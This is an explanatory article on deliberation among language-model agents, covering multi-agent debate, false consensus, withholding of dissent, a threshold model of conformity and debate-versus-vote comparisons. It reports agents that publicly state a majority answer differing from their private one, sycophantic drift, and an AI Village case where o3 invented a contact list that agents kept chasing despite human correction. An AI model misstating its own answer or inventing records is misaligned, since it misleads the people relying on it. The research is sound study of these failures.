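# Honest dissent and false consensus in deliberation among AI agents

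## How AI agents deliberate and what false consensus is

Deliberation among AI agents is a way to get one answer from several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent here is one running instance of a language model that gives its own answers and can read messages from other instances. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. They answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. A fixed rule then turns the revised answers into the group's answer.

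People build groups of AI agents because a single model makes mistakes, and often makes different mistakes on different attempts. The simplest remedy is a majority vote, which takes the agents' most common answer. A vote filters out errors well when they are independent, because the agents who are wrong then seldom give the same wrong answer. Once agents discuss a question, their errors are no longer independent, but an agent with the right answer can show the others why it is right, even when most of them disagree. Agents that started out right may also drop their answer after reading what the others wrote.

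### The basic debate loop

Most experiments use some version of a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, first circulated in 2023. Multi-agent debate, as they set it up, runs as follows:

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The controlling program copies the full replies of the other agents into a new prompt for each agent.
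3. Each agent writes an updated answer. For mathematics problems the prompt asks for one "using the solutions from other agents as additional information".
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. If the agents still differ at the end, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

The separate answers count as round one, so a two-round debate contains one revision. The main experiments ran two-round debates among three copies of GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023. For comparison, the same model answered once, answered and then double-checked itself ("reflection"), or answered six times with a majority vote. Answering six times took about as much computation as three agents answering twice.

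| Task (percent correct) | Single answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |

Each score is based on only a hundred questions, and most have an uncertainty of about four points either way, as large as debate's lead over the vote on GSM8K and MMLU. When the comparison was repeated on three separate samples of GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four, five and eight points. It also beat the vote with GPT-4. Later work has qualified the result, mainly by finding that the vote explains much of debate's gain. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists studies on both sides.

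Agents in Du and colleagues' experiments scored 63.0 percent on MMLU when they saw only each other's final answers, without the reasoning, which was no better than one agent alone. So any benefit of debate on that test seems to have come from sharing the reasoning. Debating agents reached consensus at a rate of about 89 percent on all three tasks, including MMLU, where the group was right only 71 percent of the time. If the consensus rate counts questions on which all the agents agreed, they agreed on a wrong answer for at least 18 percent of MMLU questions.

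Agents agreed faster but answered less accurately when the prompt told them to base their update on the others' opinions than when it presented those opinions as "additional advice". Du and colleagues called the agents "agreeable" and suspected that this came from the training that turns a raw language model into a polite assistant. Their own test was consistent with that explanation. After debate on MMLU, a chat-trained Llama model reached 100 percent consensus, compared with 74.3 percent for the version without that training.

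### Debate before a judge

"Debate" has another meaning in AI safety. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that AI systems argue against each other in front of a human, who decides which made the better case. They hoped that a person could supervise systems more capable than any human by watching them attack each other's claims. The debaters don't need to agree, and their final opinions don't affect the outcome.

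In the cooperative loop the same agents argue for answers and decide between them, which changes the effect of persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues (2024) studied debates with a separate judge and found that judges improved when the debating models became more persuasive. Cooperating agents have no outside judge to assess a persuasive wrong answer, so they have to decide among themselves whether to adopt it. Liang and colleagues (2023) used a hybrid in which one model defended an answer, another opposed it and a third moderated. Du and colleagues compared that design with their own on MMLU, using GPT-3.5, and report 46.0 percent for the hybrid and 71.1 percent for theirs. The comparison deserves some caution because they invented one of the methods.

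### One question, two outcomes

An invented example, using a question from GSM8K, shows what can happen inside the loop. Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says, correctly, that Courtney overstated the number by 20 percent. How many people came? The answer is 40, because 40 plus 20 percent of 40 is 48. An easy mistake is to subtract 20 percent from 48, which gives 38.4, or 38 after rounding.

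Five agents answer separately. A and B write 40; C, D and E write 38. A vote at this point would settle on 38. The table shows two ways this could continue.

| Agent | Round 1 | Run 1, round 2 | Run 1, round 3 | Run 2, round 2, public | Run 2, round 2, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| C | 38 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| D | 38 | 38 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
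| E | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Majority vote | 38 (3–2) | 40 (3–2) | 40 (4–1) | 38 (5–0) | 38 (4–1) |

In the first run, A and B keep their answer and point out that 38.4 plus 20 percent is about 46, not 48. C does the sum and switches, and D follows a round later. Both switches are corrections, meaning changes from a wrong answer to a correct one. In the second run, A and B read three solutions that all reach 38, and both write 38. A change like this, from a correct answer to a wrong one, is called a corruption. The agents, the question and the starting answers are the same in both runs, so the vote before discussion is the same too and can't be used to distinguish them.

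The second run needs two columns because an agent's public answer, which it shows to the other agents, can differ from its private answer. The private answer comes from a separate query, which tells the agent that no other agent will see the reply. A's private answer is still 40, so A is withholding, which means publicly stating the majority's answer while holding a different private one. B's private answer has moved to 38 along with its public one, which is internalization. If A had also told the group 40, that would have been honest dissent, a public statement of disagreement that matches the agent's private answer at the time. Honest dissent doesn't have to be correct. E, the only agent answering 38 at the end of the first run, is also an honest dissenter if its private answer is also 38.

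Mansuri and colleagues define these terms a little differently. They count an agent as withholding whenever its last private answer differed from the majority's and it now states the majority's answer. Internalization is the subset of these cases in which the private answer has moved too. By their count, both A and B withheld, and B also internalized. They also warn that the private answer doesn't prove what an agent believes. The public and private answers come from separate calls to the model on the same input, and the private one may reflect the wording of the question.

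Conformity means adopting an answer because others gave it, and that cause is harder to establish. The usual test is to let the agent reconsider without seeing its peers' answers. If B sees only its own first solution and stays at 40, then its peers moved it in the debate. If B changes to 38 anyway, they may not have. This comparison is necessary because agents seem to abandon correct answers even without a majority to follow. In the reflection scores above, double-checking alone lowered accuracy on MMLU from 63.9 to 57.7 percent. Even when the test shows that peers changed an agent's answer, it doesn't show whether the agent responded to their arguments or their number.

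Real debates are messier than the invented one. The concert problem comes from a failed debate that Du and colleagues printed, which had two agents instead of five. The first agent began with 40. In round two it wrote that the other agent had misread the percentage and so had the wrong answer, but in the same message it took a fifth off 48 and answered 38. Both agents gave 38 in round three. Nobody queried the first agent privately, so its private answer is unknown. With only one opponent, it had no majority to join, and the text looks more like confusion than deference. Corrections can be messy too. In another printed debate, an agent moved from 225 to 560 before reaching the correct 595. In a third, two agents started an arithmetic problem with different wrong answers and both ended on the right one, which no vote over their first answers could have produced.

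The concert transcript also shows that in the basic loop, an agent objects and revises its answer in the same message. Some later designs separate these steps by asking for a stance statement, an explicit message in which an agent says whether it agrees with a particular peer's answer, and why, before it revises its own. In some tasks, the agents start with different facts. In one such task, called a hidden profile, the facts that every agent holds favour a wrong option, and the agents can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts.

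### Asch's experiments

Much of this vocabulary comes from the social psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which a student sat in a group of seven to nine and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were confederates working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone err less than 1 percent of the time, but the 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 percent of cases under pressure. About a quarter of them never yielded. Students made 3.6 percent errors against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, and larger majorities added little. With one ally who answered truthfully, they erred a quarter as often. Even an ally who was further from the truth than the majority brought errors down to 9 percent. In interviews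 afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong and the others right, while others had gone along so as not to spoil the results. This is roughly the difference between internalization and withholding. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) still found 33 percent errors with five confederates, and 25 percent when students were paid for correct answers.

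The analogy with AI agents is imperfect in two ways. First, debating agents exchange whole solutions, whereas Asch's majority gave no reasons. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, reports instructing its members not to argue with the student. Second, Asch's students could see the right answer, whereas an agent facing a hard question may have good grounds to treat three contrary solutions as evidence. Yielding was nearly always a mistake in Asch's classroom, but for an agent it is sometimes the correction the debate is meant to produce.

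### Two senses of false consensus

The second run of the concert example ended in false consensus in both senses of the term. The first sense is agreement on a wrong answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August report for the Australian government, use the term in this sense when agents working on a task "come to agree on and reinforce a shared incorrect conclusion". They add that this typically happens in workflows that rely on a discussion and a vote to make a decision. The second sense is public agreement that doesn't match the agents' private answers. In the example, all five agents said 38 while A's private answer remained 40.

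Whether a consensus is sincere is a separate question from whether it is correct. If the correct answer is 40 and five agents all answer 38 both publicly and privately, their consensus is sincere but wrong. If all five publicly say 40 but two privately answer 38, the group has the right answer, but fewer agents support it than it appears. Detecting a wrong answer requires an answer key or some other check on the truth, while private queries can reveal false consensus even when nobody knows the answer.

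False consensus among agents is different from what psychologists call the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. Someone who votes for a small party and assumes that most of their neighbours do too shows that effect, even though no group has agreed on anything.

Reid and colleagues trace false consensus to two causes. The first is structural and arises even without discussion. Agents built on the same model, or with similar training or prompts, tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The second cause is dynamic. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and in a group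 this makes agents drift towards whatever view the others appear to hold. The drift grows stronger as more agents repeat that view.

They recommend mixing models and prompts to reduce shared errors. To reduce conformity, they suggest adding a dissenting agent, prompting agents to reconsider, condensing the discussion so that a repeated majority answer carries less weight, keeping the interaction history short, and hiding the other agents' answers when each agent first responds.

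One of Reid and colleagues' own cases shows that mixing models does not always stop an error from spreading. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents from more than one company then spent four days looking for the list, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues class this as drift in a shared understanding because no vote or decision was involved.

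## How a group of agents settles on a wrong answer

In the concert example, two agents with the right answer win over most of the group in one run and give in to it in the other. Mansuri and colleagues wrote a small mathematical model to explain why such runs end differently. It has a rate for each of four behaviours that earlier experiments had repeatedly found in groups of language models, and together these rates set a threshold. A small correct minority grows over the rounds if agents hide their disagreement less often than the threshold, but dies out if they hide it more often, and the group then settles on the wrong answer.

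### The four rates

Each agent in this withholding model has a private belief and makes a public statement, and both are simply right or wrong. The agents first answer on their own, honestly. In every later round an agent sees what several others said in the round before and notes the answer that most of them gave. An agent that agrees with the majority says so. What happens otherwise depends on the rates:

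- The withholding rate, c, is the chance that an agent facing a contrary majority states the majority's answer.
- The internalization rate, a, is the chance that an agent that has just withheld also adopts the majority's answer as its belief.
- The reconsideration rate, ρ (the Greek letter rho), applies to agents that state their own belief. Such an agent thinks again with a chance of ρ times the share of visible statements that contradict it. If ρ is 0.8 and half of the others disagree, the chance is 40 percent.
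- The remaining rate, r, is the chance that an agent that thinks again ends on the right answer, whichever answer it held before.

In the second run of the concert example, A and B both faced a contrary majority and both withheld, but only B internalized, so c is 1 and a is 0.5 in this tiny sample. In the first run nobody withheld, and C and D reconsidered while A and B were still saying 40. An agent that withholds may therefore lose its own right answer, and it also deprives the others of a reason to reconsider theirs.

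### Deriving the threshold

Reconsideration can go either way. When everyone an agent sees disagrees with it, a wrong agent becomes right with probability ρr, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability ρ(1 − r). The difference is the net correction rate, γ:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

It is positive only if r is above one half, that is, if thinking again leads to the right answer more often than not.

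The hardest test for a group is a start in which almost everyone is wrong. Let Z be the share of agents that are privately right and Y the share that are publicly right, both close to zero. Mansuri and colleagues assume a group so large that each agent in effect sees a random sample of the others, so a right agent sees nothing but wrong statements. With probability c it withholds, and it then keeps its belief with probability 1 − a. With probability 1 − c it speaks up, and it then keeps its belief unless it reconsiders and goes wrong. Its total chance of staying right is

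T = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r))

Right statements also win converts. An agent that sees q others, one of whom is right, reconsiders with probability ρ/q. But each statement reaches q agents on average, so q cancels out and every right statement produces ρr new right agents. The shares in the next round are therefore

next Z = T·Z + ρr·Y

next Y = (1 − c)·Z

A minority that exactly holds its size satisfies T + (1 − c)ρr = 1. After substituting T, this simplifies to (1 − c)γ = c·a. On the left is what the minority gains when its members speak, and on the right is what it loses when they give in. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

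c* = γ/(γ + a)

Mansuri and colleagues illustrate their model with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8. These values give a γ of 0.6 and a c* of 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so a correct minority can recover as long as its members hide fewer than about 55 percent of their disagreements.

The same two equations determine how fast the minority grows or shrinks. If it multiplies by a constant factor λ each round, then λ² − Tλ − (1 − c)ρr = 0, and the larger root is the long-run factor. At c = 0.3, T is 0.71 and the factor is about 1.18, so the minority grows. At c = 0.7, T is 0.59 and the factor is about 0.87, so it shrinks. Mansuri and colleagues give a simpler growth factor, 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, which is 1.27 at c = 0.3 and 0.83 at c = 0.7. It crosses 1 at the same withholding rate, but it overstates the speed in both directions because it leaves out the one-round delay between a belief and its effect on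 others.

The table, calculated round by round from the equations, shows how that delay affects 100 agents that start out right in a very large group where almost everyone else is wrong.

| Round | c = 0.3, privately right | c = 0.3, publicly right | c = 0.7, privately right | c = 0.7, publicly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 151 | 70 | 139 | 30 |
| 2 | 163 | 106 | 106 | 42 |
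| 3 | 200 | 114 | 96 | 32 |
| 10 | 644 | 381 | 35 | 12 |

Both minorities grow at first, because the independent answers of round 0 are all honest and prompt some wrong agents to reconsider. After three rounds at c = 0.7, nearly as many agents are privately right as at the start, but only a third of them give the right answer publicly, and a vote counts only public answers. The threshold shows where a discussion is heading, but one that lasts two or three rounds may stop well before it gets there.

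By the formula, if agents never internalize, a is 0 and c* is 1, so hiding disagreement locks in an error only if nobody ever speaks up. If r is one half or less, the group can't recover from a nearly unanimous error even when every agent is open. If γ is positive, a group that is nearly unanimous and right stays right at any withholding rate. So when the withholding rate is above c*, the group can settle on either the right or the wrong answer, depending on the share of agents that start out right.

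The threshold exists only if agents see at least three others. An agent that sees only one other treats a single right statement as the majority, so the right minority can't be outnumbered. Having more than two possible answers also helps, because the wrong agents may split their support. Two answers are the worst case because all the wrong agents support the same one.

### Two routes to failure

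A group can fail because nobody voices dissent. Then c is high, and the agents who could have corrected the others have already adopted the majority's answer in public. A group can also fail when agents voice their dissent but it changes nobody's mind. Suppose agents hide only 30 percent of their disagreements, well below the threshold c* of 0.55 in the example. If they rarely reconsider (ρ = 0.2) and nearly always internalize what they conceded (a = 0.9), γ drops to 0.12 and c* to about 0.12, so hiding 30 percent now puts the group far above the threshold.

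The distinction affects how to repair a group. Telling agents to be honest acts on c, and it reduced withholding in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments. But it does little for a group whose members hear the objection and carry on as before.

### Measuring the rates in nine language models

In August and September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues ran discussions with nine language models and estimated the rates from the logs. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral, answer directly. Several of the nine are small or fast models rather than their makers' strongest.

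The main task was a hidden profile. Five copies of one model formed a hiring panel and chose between two candidates by counting positive findings, each worth the same. Everyone received a briefing that listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. "Informed" agents also had private notes with four more findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they saw the stronger candidate ahead by five to four. The other agents' notes added two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, which left the weaker candidate ahead by four to three. The experimenters informed between zero and three agents to control how many would start out right. They generated 120 such tasks. In each of three rounds, every agent gave a recommendation and could disclose one of its private findings, but couldn't argue in free text.

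Mansuri and colleagues estimated c and a by counting how often agents withheld dissent when they had the chance to voice it, and how often those that withheld also internalized. They estimated γ by comparing how often agents facing dissent moved from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Rounds of the same task resemble each other, so treating them as independent evidence would make the estimates look too precise. To account for this, they used a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for c, a and γ, and so for c*. In tests on artificial logs with known rates, the method recovered the rates with small errors. It could not place a group above or below the threshold when the true rate was exactly c*.

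They defined the gain from discussion as the accuracy of the final majority minus the accuracy of the vote before discussion. Across 45 combinations of language model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain fell as the withholding rate rose relative to the group's own c*. The relationship held when they measured the rates on one half of the tasks and the gain on the other. When they forced every agent to state the majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared, so the relationship is at least partly causal.

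The reasoning models withheld less than the others but were still above their thresholds under every instruction, because they internalized so readily that c* was very low. In this kind of failure, agents voice dissent but persuade nobody. Mansuri and colleagues then switched reasoning off in five of the models and turned it down as far as possible in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Withholding didn't change consistently. Internalization fell or stayed the same, while net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six. Agents that reasoned less were more likely to keep their own answer in private, so they could correct the group later. With reasoning on, agents also tended to disclose evidence supporting their own answer.

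This does not yet justify switching reasoning off in general. The hiring task requires only counting, and its design largely determines how many agents start with the right answer. On a hard mathematics problem, reasoning would also improve the agents' first answers. Switching it off might then do more harm to those answers than a larger gain from discussion could make up for.

In the reasoning models, most of the rounds counted as "withholding" were ones in which the evidence shared in the discussion favoured the majority and the agent's private answer had also moved. Such an agent may have followed the evidence it could see, which in a hidden profile leads to the wrong answer. The cause would then be incomplete evidence rather than reluctance to object. Agents that said one thing and privately answered another appeared mainly in the GPT-4o-mini groups and under instructions to be cohesive.

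### Results on other tasks

Mansuri and colleagues repeated the measurements on three existing benchmarks, dividing the clues among the agents. In HiddenBench, each private clue rules out one wrong option. MedEInst contains medical cases in which one altered finding changes the diagnosis. MuSiQue asks questions whose answers depend on facts from several documents. On HiddenBench and MedEInst, the gain again fell as withholding rose above the threshold. The gain was large on HiddenBench and small on the other two.

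On MuSiQue the relationship was unclear. Net correction was negative for every group, meaning that agents facing dissent switched from right to wrong more readily than from wrong to right. In that case the formula sets c* to zero and predicts no recovery, but the groups still gained a little from discussion. Mansuri and colleagues point to two features of the task that the two-option equations leave out. Agents answered in free text, so the wrong answers were scattered over many phrases and didn't form one rival majority. Any document an agent disclosed also stayed visible to everyone for the rest of the discussion.

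The choice of benchmark affected withholding about as much as the instructions did. Withholding was lowest on HiddenBench, where an agent with a private clue has a clear reason to object. It was highest on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral and even the decisive one is weak compared with the shared case description. In the hiring task, one finding changes the count by only one. An agent's willingness to dissent seems to depend partly on how good its reason for dissenting is.

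### How far the model can be trusted

The equations assume two options, identical agents, a fixed pattern of communication and a single session. Their derivation also assumes a very large group, while the experiments used four or five agents for three rounds. The equations further assume that an agent's chance of reconsidering rises in proportion to the dissent it sees, and this simplification has the least support in the logs. When Mansuri and colleagues replayed the same transcripts with the dissent shuffled, the proportional pattern appeared in only a minority of settings. GPT-4o-mini's private answers changed whether or not anyone visibly disagreed. The researchers therefore use γ to describe which way answers moved, without claiming that dissent caused the movement.

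Simulated discussions using the estimated rates matched the real groups when the first majority was right, but underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong one. Real groups recovered when private clues entered the shared evidence, a process the equations leave out. The withholding model is therefore better at ranking groups by how much discussion will help them than at predicting how often a particular group will recover from an error.

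### Why similar agents follow the majority

Two earlier theories, which start from different assumptions, are more pessimistic about discussion. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) assumes that a language model first infers an underlying idea, or "latent concept", from what it reads and then answers from that idea. Once the idea is fixed, the wording of the question and of the other agents' replies has no further effect on the answer. The support for an idea is then the product of how plausible it is in advance, how well it fits the question, and how well it fits each of the replies.

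Because the terms multiply, repeated mistakes can outweigh the evidence from the question. Suppose the question alone makes the right idea four times as likely as a wrong one, and each mistaken reply is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. Two mistaken replies cancel the question's advantage, and five make the wrong idea eight times as likely as the right one. The agent reading them treats each reply as separate evidence, even if five copies of one model made the same mistake for the same reason.

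Estornell and Liu prove three results of this kind:

- With identical agents, the chance that another round changes the most likely idea goes to zero as the number of agents grows.
- As the number of similar replies grows, the idea they share comes to determine the next answer completely, drowning out the other replies and the question itself.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected share of right answers at the end. They call a mistake a misconception when the model finds that a wrong idea explains most questions of a certain kind better than the true one.

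Experimenters tested whether GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral follow the majority. Each model read eleven replies, and the experimenters varied how many of them gave a randomly chosen answer. The more replies gave that answer, the more likely the model was to give it too. Keeping only the five most dissimilar replies weakened the effect.

The first two theorems describe what happens as the number of agents or repetitions grows without limit, so they don't rule out gains in small groups. In Estornell and Liu's tests with six copies of GPT-3.5, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 53 percent when the copies answered alone to 88 percent after an ordinary debate, although the paper reports no majority vote for comparison.

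Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studies the same problem with equations physicists use for interacting magnetic spins. Okawa reports collective bias in debates about investments and in debates where agents judge other models' output.

### Why debate alone may change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, derive a neutral result from a model in which each agent has a weight for every possible answer. An agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. To answer, the agent uses its weights to draw a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. After each round, it adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

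In a group of five identical agents that all see each other's answers, each agent starts with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is therefore 40 percent, so on average two of the five will give it. If exactly two do, the weights become 4 and 6, and the belief stays at 40 percent. If four do, the belief rises to 60 percent, and if none does, it falls to 20 percent. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the belief after the round equals the belief before it. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

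Corrections and corruptions still happen in such a debate, but they cancel out on average. The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it sees, itself included. This holds for identical agents who all see each other, but it can fail for agents arranged in a line or a ring. If the agents differ but all see each other, the group's average belief stays level, provided each agent carries the same total weight and so is equally hard to move.

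The theorem concerns each agent's belief, not the accuracy of the group's vote. Discussion can make the vote less accurate by making the agents' errors less independent. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that N agents whose answers have a correlation k are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)k) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to fewer than two. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found experimentally that the vote before discussion accounted for most of debate's benefit.

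### The assumption that lets discussion help

In Choi and colleagues' update, a right answer and a wrong answer each add one unit of weight, so the procedure does not favour the truth. The withholding model can favour it, because agents that think again end on the right answer with probability r, which may exceed one half. If r is one half, γ and c* are both zero and the correct minority has no way to grow.

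Liu and colleagues isolated this assumption by adding one term to Choi and colleagues' update. Each agent also privately critiques the responses it reads and adds weight to answers based on that critique. Expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique puts a larger share of its weight on that answer than the agent's current belief does. Without this advantage, the update is a martingale again.

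Suppose that each of the five agents above adds one unit of weight from its critique, with 70 percent going to the right answer. The expected belief rises from 40 to about 42.7 percent. If the critique keeps the same advantage in the next round, the rise is only about 1.8 points, because the agent has accumulated more weight. The improvement grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike and the vote becomes less effective. These effects would explain why debates often improve early, peak and then decline.

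Confidence can also move a group towards the right answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, weight each answer by the confidence its agent reports. They prove that this raises expected belief in the right answer, provided that confident answers are more often right. Choi and colleagues favour the right answer more directly, by letting an agent keep it once the agent has produced it. This requires the answer key, so it shows only how much a perfect way of favouring right answers would help.

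Theorems that favour debate also depend on their premises. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reason from latent concepts, as Estornell and Liu do, but give conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one of these conditions as an "initial correct seed", meaning that the right answer must have some support before discussion begins. *When Debate Helps* (2026) treats neutrality as a boundary case, since practical debates can involve more than the mixing of answers seen in weak ones.

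| Theory | What other agents' answers do | What favours the truth | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estornell and Liu | Similar replies multiply the support for one idea | The question, until enough similar replies outweigh it | Agents converge on the majority |
| Choi and colleagues | Each answer adds one unit of weight | Nothing | Expected belief stays level |
| Liu and colleagues | As above, plus a private critique | A critique that leans towards the right answer | Belief rises, by less each round |
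| Zhu and colleagues | Confident answers add more weight | Confidence that tracks correctness | Belief rises |
| Mansuri and colleagues | A contrary majority can silence and convert | Reconsideration that ends right more often than not | Recovery if c is below c* |

Whether real agents have such a pull towards the truth varies with the task. In Mansuri and colleagues' main estimates, r was close to one, but on MuSiQue, agents that faced dissent moved in the wrong direction on balance. The hiring task also creates its own pull, because each new finding the agents disclose tends to favour the right candidate. When all agents have the same information, the pull can come only from their ability to tell good reasoning from bad.

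Training can strengthen this ability, though the gains so far look modest. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to report its confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. On GSM8K, accuracy after debate rose from 84.7 to 91.0 percent, but a majority vote without debate had scored 90.8.

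## Discussion or a vote when all agents have the same information

When every agent reads the same question and nothing else, no agent has a fact that the others lack. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if the messages depend only on a shared prompt, a perfect reasoner who has read the prompt learns nothing more about the answer from the discussion. Language models are not perfect reasoners, so extra computation can still help them. They can use it to read each other's solutions, but they can also use it to reconsider alone, or to produce more separate answers and vote. Discussion is worth running on such questions only if it does better than these alternatives with a similar amount of computation.

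### What a fair comparison requires

A debate among five agents over two rounds makes ten calls to a model. Comparing it with a single answer confuses the effect of the discussion with the effect of nine extra calls. Even the number of calls understates the cost, because from the second round on each agent also has to read the others' replies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers that use as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a debate among K agents over T rounds:

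answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the reply's share of the tokens in one separate answer, prompt and reply combined. If the prompt and reply are equally long, r is 0.5, and the five-agent debate uses as many tokens as a vote over 10 + 10 = 20 separate answers. A third round raises this number to 35 separate answers.

The computing budgets don't always have to match exactly. If an alternative does at least as well with no more computation, discussion wasn't worth the computation it used. But if discussion beats an alternative that used less, the extra computation may explain the gain, so a win is evidence for discussion only when the alternative had at least as large a budget.

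Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies. A multi-agent system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it no longer led when the baseline drew several answers. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens.

### Debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues, whose theorem predicts no average gain from discussion, also ran one of the broadest comparisons of debate and voting. They tested a group of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and a group of five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on seven benchmarks. The vote used the agents' first answers, before any debate, so it took less computation than every debate in the table.

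| Average over seven tasks (percent) | Single answer | Vote | 2 rounds of debate | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Debate did better on most of the tasks than these averages suggest, because much of its deficit comes from mathematics. On arithmetic, Qwen was right 99 percent of the time with a vote and 76 percent after two rounds of debate. On GSM8K the figures were 94.0 and 88.7 percent. When a group's first vote is almost always right, discussion has few errors to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones. On the other five tasks, debate averaged 1.3 points more than the vote with Qwen and 1.4 points less with Llama. It did best with Qwen on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where it scored 85.7 percent against the vote's 83.0.

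Changing the debate format didn't change the overall result much. Letting each agent see only some of the others gave about the same average, while routing everything through a central agent lowered Qwen's average to 65.5 percent. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.0 percent on GSM8K after debate and 94.3 percent with a vote. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents different professions, debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2 to 82.4 percent) but lower on GSM8K (80.3 to 93.7 percent). They also had agents summarize news articles, where no simple vote is possible, and the quality scores barely changed from round to round.

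They then tried to improve the debate's results by tying it to the vote. Under one rule, an agent kept its answer whenever that answer matched the previous round's majority, and under the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both rules raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76.3 percent, slightly below the plain vote.

A vote is also about as accurate as a debate when both use the same number of replies. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models from eleven developers. It compared a debate among three copies of a model over three rounds, nine replies in all, with a vote over nine separate answers. Averaged over two mathematics tasks and two multiple-choice tests, a single answer was right 80.4 percent of the time, debate 84.4 percent and the vote 84.8 percent. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because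 the copies had to read earlier replies. In groups that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent with the first exchange of answers and then stayed flat through five rounds.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may have affected other experiments. Long debates silently exceeded the amount of text that some models can take in at once. Before they fixed this, debate appeared to score 1.8 points lower than the vote; afterwards the two were level.

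### Reconsidering alone or with peers

Agents in a debate get a second look at the question, while a vote over first answers doesn't give them one. If debate does better, the improvement may come from the second look rather than from the peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The researchers had later answers for 1,040 of these, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

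Each agent then answered each disputed question again under three conditions, in separate calls that all started from its own first answer. In the first condition, self-reflection, the agent saw nothing from its peers. In the second, it saw its four peers' answers, and in the third, it saw their answers and reasoning.

Agents changed 37.0 percent of their answers when they saw nothing from their peers, 46.9 percent after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.6 percent after also seeing the reasoning. Attributing every changed answer in an ordinary debate to the peers would therefore have greatly overstated their influence.

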